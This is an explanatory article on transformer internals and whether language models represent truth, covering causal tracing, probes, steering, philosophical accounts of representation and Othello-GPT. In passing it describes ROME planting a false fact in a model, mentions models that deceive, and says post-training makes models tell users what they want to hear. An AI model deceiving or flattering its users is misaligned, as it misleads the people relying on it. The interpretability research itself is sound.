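# What language models trained to predict text represent about truth and relevance

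## The parts of a decoder-only transformer and how it is trained

Decoder-only transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and most other current language models, learn to predict the next piece of a text. They have no part designed to mark a statement as true, relevant or important. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether training still produces such marks inside the model.

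A neural network of this kind performs a long series of multiplications and additions on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, which start at random values and are adjusted during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. The transformer's encoder processed the source sentence, and its decoder produced the translation. Decoder-only models keep just the decoder. They process a text from left to right and output, at every position, a probability for each possible next word. The prompt "The capital of France is" can serve as an example of how they do this.

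### From prompt to probabilities

A separate program, the tokeniser, first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models used in much of the research below, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. We assume here that the tokeniser splits the prompt into five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "France" and "is".

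Each token's embedding is its row in a large table of numbers. This vector has 512 numbers in the original transformer and several thousand in current models. Models such as GPT-2 add a second vector to the embedding that depends only on the token's position in the text, because embeddings alone don't encode word order. Vaswani and colleagues compared fixed position vectors, built from sine and cosine waves, with learned ones and got nearly identical results.

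The sum of the two vectors is the first state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. For position i and layer l:

hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = hᵢ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + aᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ + mᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Here h is the running vector, a is what the layer's attention heads add, and m is what its MLP (the feed-forward block) adds. Each layer adds to h without replacing it. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) explains that mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer such networks, takes this vector, the residual stream, as its primary unit of analysis. Most of the experiments on truth and relevance either read it or alter it.

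Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. From the vector at each position a head computes three shorter vectors, each by multiplication with a learned matrix: a query, a key and a value. To update the position of "is", the head multiplies the query at "is" with the key at every position up to and including "is", which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores into positive proportions that sum to 1. These are the attention weights, and the head's output is the average of the values in those proportions. For all positions at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

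Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The number dₖ is the length of a key, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and training makes almost no progress when the softmax receives large scores. Suppose the scaled scores for the five tokens are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0. The weights are then about 0.03, 0.24, 0.03, 0.66 and 0.03, so the head copies mostly from "France" and somewhat from "capital". Another matrix maps the result back to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream at "is". A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so no token receives information from the tokens after it. An attention weight is the proportion in which the head copies from a token, not a score of the token's relevance, although the names "query" and "key" suggest a search for what matters.

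The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function (the original one sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies by a second matrix:

MLP(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

The MLP's middle vector is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A normalisation step keeps the numbers in a workable range. GPT-2 and its successors apply this step before each attention or MLP block, whereas the original transformer applied it after.

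After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at "is" into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the prediction therefore depends only on the final vector at the last token, so the layers must have moved all the information relevant to the next word into that vector. To generate text, a program picks a token with a fairly high probability, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again.

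| Part | What the designers fix | What training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Tokeniser | The vocabulary and the rule for cutting | Nothing; it is ready before training starts |
| Embedding | The length of the vectors | The numbers in each token's vector |
| Residual stream | Every layer adds to it | What its directions stand for |
| Attention | The number of heads, the formula, the mask | The query, key, value and output matrices |
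| MLP | The inner width and the non-linear function | Both matrices and their offsets |
| Normalisation | The formula and where it applies | A few scaling factors |
| Unembedding | One score per token, then softmax | The matrix |

According to the middle column, no part is dedicated to truth, relevance or importance. If the model represents any of the three, it must do so through a pattern in the learned numbers in the right column.

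### Where "Paris" comes from

The word "Paris" stands nowhere in the prompt, so the parameters have to supply it. Early work on how they do so concentrated on the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that one can write an MLP, leaving out the offsets, as a sum over many small units:

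MLP(x) = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Each unit has a key kᵢ from the first matrix and a value vᵢ from the second. These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention. The better the incoming vector x matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the MLP adds to the residual stream. In this sense the block works as a learned memory.

To find out what the keys match, researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. The patterns were mostly superficial in the lower layers, such as texts ending in the word "substitutes", and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows. The evidence on the values is thinner. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring next token matched the word that actually followed the key's top example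 in up to 3.5% of cases, far above chance (0.0004%) but low in absolute terms. A typical input also activates hundreds of units, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single unit, so one cannot simply read facts from the memory one at a time.

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls specific facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In the corrupted run, noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle" disrupts the prediction. The last run repeats the corrupted one but restores a chosen internal state to its clean value, to measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered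 the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested the idea that MLP layers store facts as key-value pairs. It rewrote one MLP matrix so that the key for "Space Needle" returned a value for "Paris". On a standard test of such edits, the method, ROME, made the model give the new answer 99.8% of the time. The edit inserts a false association with the same operation that would insert a true one, and no step labels the entry as true or false, so the MLP, at least as a storage device, does not distinguish between them.

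Later work has kept the outline of this picture and changed a good deal of the detail. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, blocked or deleted parts of the computation in GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 facts each, and found three steps. Applied to the French example, they run as follows:

1. Early MLPs load the vector at "France" with many things associated with the country. Deleting the early MLP outputs cut the share of such associations by about 88%; deleting attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.
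2. Information about the relation, here "capital", reaches the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers draw from "France" the one association that the relation picks out. In GPT-2, attention outputs at the last position had the predicted word as their top token in at least one layer for 68.2% of the queries, MLP outputs for 31.3%.

The heads in the third step pass the answer along and also raise its rank. On average, the right word ranked only around 1,000th in the subject's own vector before a head moved it to the top. For 30.2% of these events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the team found a head whose own parameters linked the subject to the answer, so some facts are stored in the attention matrices too. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still presents a version of these steps as the standard account, but adds that several mechanisms contribute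 and that their contributions add together.

ROME's success is weaker evidence about where a model stores facts than it first seemed. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited each of them at various layers. Knowing where tracing located a fact barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

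Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* and found that early MLP layers contributed more to factual recall in the GPT and Llama families, while early attention layers contributed more in Qwen-based models. The evidence for this difference is limited, since one of their three tests did not show it and they used only 100 facts per model.

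In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading". For 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for a set of layers, none of them removable, that the subject's vector must pass through for the model to answer correctly. The average path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and many paths skipped layers in between. For 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen, they also found an alternative path, usually longer and deeper. They leave open whether the model uses these alternative paths in an ordinary run.

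*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still counts the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLPs store facts. The best reading of the evidence is probably that MLPs hold much of a model's factual content, spread over several layers and partly duplicated, and that attention heads hold some of it.

### The cross-entropy loss

Training is what fills these memories. Engineers feed the model a passage, compare its prediction at each position with the token that actually follows, and compute the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

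loss = −ln p(actual next token)

Suppose the vocabulary contains only Paris, Lyon and Rome, and the model gives them scores of 6, 3 and 2 after "The capital of France is". Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Here e⁶ ≈ 403.4, e³ ≈ 20.1 and e² ≈ 7.4 sum to about 430.9, so the probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The loss is −ln 0.936, or about 0.07, if the text continues with "Paris", and −ln 0.017, or about 4.07, if it continues with "Rome".

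An algorithm then works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would reduce the loss, and makes that change. The score of the token that comes next in the text gets an upward push of 1 minus that token's probability, and every other token's score gets a downward push equal to that token's probability.

| | Paris | Lyon | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 |
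| Push if the text has "Paris" | +0.064 | −0.047 | −0.017 |
| Push if the text has "Rome" | −0.936 | −0.047 | +0.983 |

Applying the last row to the scores in full would raise the probability of Rome from 0.017 to about 0.10 and lower that of Paris to about 0.80. Real updates are far smaller and change parameters that many other predictions share, but the direction is the same. In this example, the false sentence produces a correction about fifteen times larger than the true one, only because the model gave "Rome" a low probability.

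The loss depends only on the model's probabilities and the token that came next. The fact that Paris is the capital of France affects the loss only through what people have written about it. This leaves open whether a model might learn a usable signal for truth because the signal helps it predict text.

### Post-training

Next-token training alone produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Engineers usually begin by training the model on examples of instructions and good responses. They then have it produce several answers to the same prompt, collect ratings from people or from a second model trained to predict such ratings, and adjust the parameters to make highly rated answers more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein write that models "get better at telling users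 what they want to hear" this way. Ratings favour true answers only as far as the raters recognise and prefer them. Training can also use an automatic check, for instance of the result of a calculation, which scores the output for correctness. Neither method adds a part to the network dedicated to truth.

### Probes, steering and patching

Researchers looking for learned signals in an open model have full access to its internal vectors. One tool for studying these vectors is a probe, a small classifier separate from the model. To fit a probe, researchers run the model on many labelled statements, record the residual stream h at a chosen layer and token, and find weights w and an offset b so that w · h + b is high for one label and low for the other. For example, a probe fitted on sentences like "Paris is in France" (true) and "Paris is in Japan" (false) would then have to classify "Lima is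 in Peru" from its vector, without the text as input.

Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means the ranking is systematically reversed. If a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two false ones 0.7 and 0.2, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

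Unlike a probe, which only reads the residual stream, steering changes it during a run. One adds a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, so that h becomes h + αv, and observes how the output changes. For example, one could subtract the average vector at "France" from the average vector at "Italy", add the difference while the model processes "The capital of France is", and see whether the prediction changes from Paris to Rome.

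Activation patching is more targeted. Causal tracing, described above, is one form of it; another replaces the noise with a second, meaningful prompt. One records the activity of a component on a clean prompt, runs the model on the contrasting prompt, and swaps in the recorded activity at that component alone. Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, express the effect as a fraction, where D is the difference between the scores of two competing answers:

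effect = (D patched − D corrupted) / (D clean − D corrupted)

Suppose the clean prompt is "The capital of France is" and the corrupted one is "The capital of Italy is", and the score of Paris minus that of Rome is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. If patching a component raises the difference from −4 to 2, the component has restored 6 of the 8 points, an effect of 0.75. A low effect is harder to interpret than a high one, because a component may matter in the ordinary run and yet seem unnecessary when an experimenter disables it, if another component compensates. Hochman and colleagues found that such alternative paths are common.

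## What it takes for a network to represent something

Whether a probe or a patching experiment shows that a model represents truth depends on what "represent" means. Machine-learning researchers often apply the word to any vector between a network's input and its output, and in that sense every layer of every model represents something. Philosophers and neuroscientists usually require more. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews the concept across these fields and sorts it into three levels: representations as information, as usable, and as used. It doesn't rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research, but claims at different levels need different evidence.

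### Information, usability and use

At the least demanding level, an internal state represents a feature of the world if the two are statistically dependent. The usual measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The entropy H(X) measures how surprising the values of X are on average, and H(X | Y) is the entropy that remains after learning Y. Suppose half the statements in a test set are true, and a unit in the network is active on 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. An observer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a statement is true and has about 0.47 bits left after looking at the unit, so the unit carries about 0.53 bits of information about the statement's truth.

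This definition is easy to apply but excludes very little. As Baker and colleagues point out, it implies that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Anyone with an atlas can work out from the words "Lima is in Peru" that the statement is true, so any vector that preserves those words carries information about the statement's truth and, by this definition, represents it.

Correlation also can't account for misrepresentation. If the unit above were active on 10% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones, it would still carry 0.53 bits of information about whether a statement is true. Baker and colleagues give the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. It's natural to say that the person's visual system misrepresents where the object is, yet its states carry as much information about the object's location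 as before.

A related problem is determining what a state represents. Suppose a unit responds to true statements and also to popular myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. It could be a truth detector that gets myths wrong, or a flawless detector of statements that are true or widely repeated. The correlations fit both descriptions, but the unit misrepresents the myths as true only if the first is correct.

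At the second level, the information must be useful for the system's goals, in a format that later parts of the system could read, or both. Researchers usually test the format with a linear probe. For example, the retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but no linear probe could extract it. The brain needs several more stages of processing to make that information explicit. These stages can make the information more usable but can't add to it, and the layers of a language model may do the same for facts.

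At the usable level, a state can misrepresent something because researchers assume the system has a task. If a brain area's job is to detect faces, its response to an electrical outlet is an error. A researcher who assumes a different job may see no error. This level also explains only how a system could work, since a state may be easy to read and still affect nothing.

The most demanding level requires that the system uses the state. Neuroscientists have shown this for motion perception by intervening on a brain area called MT, which changes a monkey's judgement of which way a field of dots is moving. In language models, researchers intervene by patching and steering. They can now trace a mistake to the state that caused it and tell misrepresentation from misuse. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* gives the example of using a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels, which is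 misuse because the map is accurate.

Showing that a system uses an internal state may not settle what that state represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small dark moving spots and drives the frog to snap at prey. They still disagree about whether the region's activity represents food or small moving objects. Requiring use also excludes information that a system might need later, such as a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound but doesn't yet understand.

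### Where the possibility of error comes from

Philosophers have tried to explain how some states can be wrong. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. Information in this sense can't be false. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) also makes this point, saying that someone who lies misrepresents the world and does not pass on false information. Dretske allowed for error by holding that a state represents what it reliably indicated at the end of a learning period. The state is wrong if it later occurs when that thing is absent.

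Teleosemantic theories, which Ruth Millikan and others developed, explain representation by function instead. Unlike a warm rock, a thermometer can be wrong about the temperature, because its function is to show it. In animals, these functions come from natural selection. Karen Neander argued that certain states in toads represent small, dark, moving things, because toads with these states caught more flies.

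Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) applies this idea to language models. Training keeps the parameter settings that reduce the loss, much as selection keeps traits that help an animal survive, so the resulting states can have functions. Unlike random mutation, training changes parameters in a calculated direction, but Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't matter, because training and selection both set a standard for whether a state is working normally or abnormally.

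Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the contents of the 64 squares from the model's internal vectors with an error rate of 1.7%, and when they edited those vectors, the predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. This is good evidence that the model represents the board. The same argument is harder to apply to truth. Othello-GPT's training text was a reliable guide to the board because legal moves depend on the board, but ordinary text includes falsehoods. A state that helped to predict ordinary text might have the function of tracking either what is true or what people tend to assert, much as the frog's state might represent either food or small moving objects.

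Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires the possibility of error. Harding's criteria for representation in language models are information, use and the possibility of misrepresentation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third. He requires that a state carry information the system can exploit, and that it play a causal role in robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Harding includes the third criterion because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that a driver who reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will always get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that shows only the highways correctly.

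The reply shows that accuracy and success don't always go together, but misrepresentation still explains some failures. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that has to compare its inputs. The network marks two different inputs as the same, which helps explain why it gives the wrong answer. The dispute matters little for truth, since anything that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly.

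### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal signal for truth as a model's belief. Such a signal would mark a statement as true or false, perhaps with some level of confidence, and the model would use it in working out what to write. A signal can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | A case that meets it | A case that fails it | A rival that can also pass |
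|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High scores for "Paris is the capital of France" and other settled facts, low scores for settled falsehoods | Scores no better than chance on the same statements | "True and easy to verify online" |
| Coherence | Equal scores for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" | 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.8 for "Paris is not in France" | "True in the world of a certain novel" |
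| Uniformity | A direction fitted on cities also sorts statements about plants | A direction sorts statements about numbers but not about cities | "Widely asserted" |
| Use | Pushing "75 is bigger than 50" towards false makes the model recommend the $75 record player as the cheaper one | The same push leaves the answer as it was | A state that favours the word "True" whatever the statement |

Accuracy is required only on questions that the model should be able to answer, so a probe doesn't fail for giving an odd answer about free will or the benefits of multivitamins. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on much of the internet. The drawback of using only settled questions is that truth coincides on them with many other properties, including acceptance by scientists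 and belief among most Westerners.

Coherence requires that the scores roughly obey logic and probability theory, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. For example, the scores for "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" and "The number of stars in the Milky Way is odd" should add up to 1. Some published truth probes have failed on sentences containing "not". Coherence alone is not enough, because scores that matched a consistent fiction would also be coherent.

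Uniformity matters more in practice than the other conditions, because researchers most want to read a model's beliefs on topics where they don't know the answers. They can do that only if a probe fitted on familiar topics also works on unfamiliar ones. If a model tracked truth differently for each topic, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single representation of truth.

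Use is the hardest condition to test. For grammar, the expected effect is clear. If an experimenter changes the representation of "these" from plural to singular in "I ate these", then "apple" should become more likely relative to "apples". A belief has no such fixed effect. Accurate beliefs help both a model that tries to inform and one that tries to deceive, but the two would write different things. The imagined record-player case in the table works because the prompt supplies a goal, to save money. Yetman thinks the condition needs to be more precise, and would require the representation to play a causal role in robust behaviour connected with its content.

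The conditions rule out more together than separately. The property "true and easy to verify online" can be mistaken for truth when the test uses only familiar facts. But an obscure truth and its negation both lack this property, so a coherence test on obscure statements would distinguish it from truth.

### Why a successful probe may show little

A probe can succeed without the model representing anything of interest, because the probe learns from labelled examples. In Goldstein and Levinstein's Othello example, if a model's vectors merely preserved the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game from its own training and work out the board. A truth probe could likewise recover the words "Lima" and "Peru" and learn from the labels that they belong together.

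Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for whether a probe reads information from a network's vectors or memorises the task. They trained probes to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the vectors of ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised which word has which label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

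| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was only 0.1 points better at the real task but far better at memorising, which is a reason to prefer linear probes. However, Hewitt and Liang found that complex probes were more accurate on a harder grammatical task, perhaps because some information isn't available in linear form.

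Another check is to run the probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors through layers with random parameters, and a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. An accuracy of 97% is therefore weak evidence of what the trained layers learned. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random layers and 26.0 and 31.4 for the trained ones, which suggests that probes on the trained layers relied less on recognising individual words.

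Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a baseline is needed but argues that these tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probed model had random parameters. The score therefore depends on the model's vectors as well as the probe's own ability.

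Researchers still use the method and adapt it to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether probes could tell successful internal states from failed ones. Because the probes might only detect a state's position in the text, one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

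A highly selective probe may still be detecting a correlate of a property, so *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that the vectors genuinely encode the property. Random labels can reveal that a probe memorises, but they can't show whether it reads "true" or "easy to verify online", because neither property is random and a probe that reads either would be just as selective. The only way to tell is to test the probe on statements where truth and the suspected correlate differ.

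### One probe, four conditions

Suppose a linear probe correctly classifies 95% of new statements, such as "Lima is in Peru" and "Lima is in Kenya", as true or false. The same kind of probe reaches only 60% when each city gets a random label that applies to every statement about it, and 57% when it does the original task on an untrained copy of the model. The probe meets the accuracy condition, and most of its success comes from something the model learned. But the model might have learned which words appear together rather than which statements are true, since "Lima" appears with "Peru" in texts far more often than with "Kenya".

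To test coherence, the researchers insert "not" into 200 true statements, which makes them false. The probe still classifies 180 of them as true, as expected if it detects whether a city and a country go together. The researchers then fit a new probe on both kinds of sentence. It is 94% accurate on each and gives "Peru contains Lima" nearly the same score as "Lima is in Peru". This is a clear improvement, but the new probe could still be detecting the association and reversing its answer whenever a sentence contains "not".

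To test uniformity, they apply the new probe to other topics without refitting it. It gets 88% right on rivers and mountains, 61% on animals and 57% on arithmetic. It works for geography but hardly at all for the other two topics, so its output on a medical claim would be unreliable.

To test whether the model uses the signal found by the probe, the researchers give it the text "Lima is in Peru. Ana is posting a parcel to Lima, so on the label she writes the country". While the model processes the first sentence, they push its vectors along the probe's direction towards false. If the model relied on this signal, "Peru" should become much less likely. Its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and a random push of the same size has the same effect. The model may have another route to the answer, so the result doesn't prove that the signal is unused. But it gives no evidence that the model uses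 the signal either, so the probe stays at the usable level, where information about geography can be read from the vectors. If the probability of "Peru" had dropped to 0.30 and the random push had changed nothing, the researchers would have had a good case for a belief-like representation of geographical facts, though not yet of truth in general.

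## The argument that predicting text leaves no room for truth

Some researchers doubt that any experiment could find a signal for truth in a language model, because they think a system that learns only to predict text has no use for truth and no access to it. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Training rewards a language model only for the probability it gives to the next token.
2. A system represents only what its training rewards, or only what it has had contact with.
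3. Training does not reward truth, and a model that receives nothing but text has no contact with the facts that make statements true.
4. So the model does not represent truth, and its output is only a statistical continuation of the prompt.

Few authors spell out all four steps, and different authors rely on different halves of the second premise. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who popularised the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models, denied that such a model has any communicative intent or any model of the world. Their reason, quoted in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), was that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener".

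Levinstein and Herrmann also quote a 2022 paper by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan. He argued that the "bare-bones" model, meaning the trained network without the chat program around it, only predicts sequences, so its internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of what it predicts. He accepted that a model contains knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda would, he wrote, be a figure of speech.

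Many readers took this to mean that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore can't have beliefs. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, rejects that reading and regrets some of his wording. He says he was asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not making a claim about what such systems ultimately are. But the stronger claim, that a next-token predictor can't have beliefs, still has defenders and deserves an answer.

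### Three meanings of "statistical continuation"

The conclusion of the argument is hard to assess because "statistical continuation" can mean at least three things.

A program can predict text by lookup, storing which words have followed which strings of words and reproducing the proportions. It would complete "The capital of France is" correctly if the sentence were common enough in its records, but would have no basis for a prediction if the sentence were new.

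It can also mean prediction through hidden variables, which are quantities that never appear in the data but help to predict it. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the idea with a coin of unknown bias. Suppose the coin comes from a box in which half the coins are fair and half land heads 90% of the time, and it has just landed heads three times in a row. A program that only tabulated the record would predict heads with certainty. A better forecaster first works out which kind of coin it probably is. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125 with a fair coin and 0.9³ = 0.729 with a biased one, so

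p(biased | three heads) = 0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.85

p(heads next) ≈ 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84

A forecaster predicting coin flips sees only a record of heads and tails and is not rewarded for identifying the coin, but still estimates the coin's bias because doing so improves the predictions. For text, useful hidden variables might include the writer's native language, the writer's opinions, or whether a statement is true.

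On the third meaning, anything that outputs probabilities for the next token produces statistical continuations. That would include a physicist who uses her knowledge of physics to guess the next word of a textbook. Grzankowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, object to the word "just" on similar grounds. They accept that engineers build and train these models to predict tokens, but think that reducing the models to this task underrates them.

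The first premise supports only the third meaning, which is too trivial to rule anything out. To exclude truth, the sceptic needs the network to work by something like lookup. Whether a given network does has to be tested by experiment, and the answer can also change during training. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a model on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2. Early in training the model answered all its training problems correctly but did badly on new ones, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data it was highly accurate on new problems too. By then it was placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there, and it later dropped the memorised answers. Clock arithmetic is a tiny and perfectly regular domain, so the study shows that training can replace lookup with something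 better, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

### A goal does not settle the means

Levinstein and Herrmann's main reply is to the claim that a system represents only what its training rewards. They compare the model to an investor who cares only about profit. She still has beliefs about companies, because she needs accurate ones to make money. Likewise, a model whose only goal is to predict the next token may track the truth as a means to that goal. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, whose wording is easier to predict for a system with some grasp of physics.

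Herrmann and Levinstein point out that natural selection favours reproduction rather than truth as such, yet humans track the truth "at least in some domains some of the time". Accurate beliefs about predators and food helped our ancestors survive.

Selection doesn't always favour accurate beliefs, or any beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann cite work on situations in which organisms do better if they misperceive what they stand to gain or lose from an interaction, and models in which it isn't worth learning about the environment at all. For instance, an animal that meets the same conditions all its life may do best with a fixed response.

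Another difference weakens the analogy for truth in particular. An animal that mistakes a snake for a stick gets bitten even if every other member of its species does the same, but a language model that repeats a popular error gets a low loss as long as the text repeats it too. The pressure towards truth is therefore indirect, and its strength depends on how much knowing the truth helps to predict the text.

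The reply defeats the claim that a text predictor cannot represent truth, but it doesn't show that any model does. Levinstein and Herrmann make the same point, and say that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

The first premise has also become less accurate. It describes base models well enough, but post-training sometimes rewards correct answers directly. This training still doesn't reward the model for marking statements as true, so the sceptic could restate the premise to include rewards for correct answers. The argument would then depend even more on the second premise.

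### Othello-GPT as a test

Othello-GPT, the model trained on lists of moves, tests both halves of the second premise. Training rewarded it only for predicting the next move, and it never had contact with a board.

Players of Othello take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each new disc flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same colour. A game record such as "F5 D6 C3 D3" lists only the squares where the players placed their discs. It doesn't give the current colour of any disc, which may have changed several times. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a model on such records without giving it the rules or a description of the board. The model still learned to give legal moves a high probability, and there are far too many possible games for it to memorise.

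The team also tested whether the model could handle games unlike those in its training data. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the team left out of the training data all the games that began with one particular move, and the trained model did just as well on that missing quarter. This result is hard to explain if the model was looking up whole games.

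The interventions are stronger evidence than the probes, which might have computed the board themselves. When Li and colleagues edited the model's internal vectors, the model predicted moves that fitted the edited board, including some that were illegal in the game it had received. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce. Past games contain no such boards, so the model must have computed the legal moves from something like the position of the discs.

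The second premise is false as a general claim, because a network can represent something that its training did not directly reward and that never appeared in its input. It is less clear how much this tells us about ordinary language models. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the rules of Othello amount to a kind of grammar that makes some moves acceptable and others not. Because ordinary text includes falsehoods, a model of English also has less need to track truth than Othello-GPT has to track the board.

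Even in games, a model that predicts well may not have a coherent picture of the world. Vafa and colleagues (2024), whose work Goldstein and Levinstein summarise, developed stricter tests based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems that move between a limited number of states. The idea is that two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are possible after both.

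For example, suppose two street routes end at the same corner, facing the same way. The same turns must then be possible after both. If a model allows a left turn after the first route but not the second, it doesn't have a single consistent representation of that corner. A test that checks only whether the model's most likely next turn is legal could easily miss this, because "straight on" may be legal in both cases.

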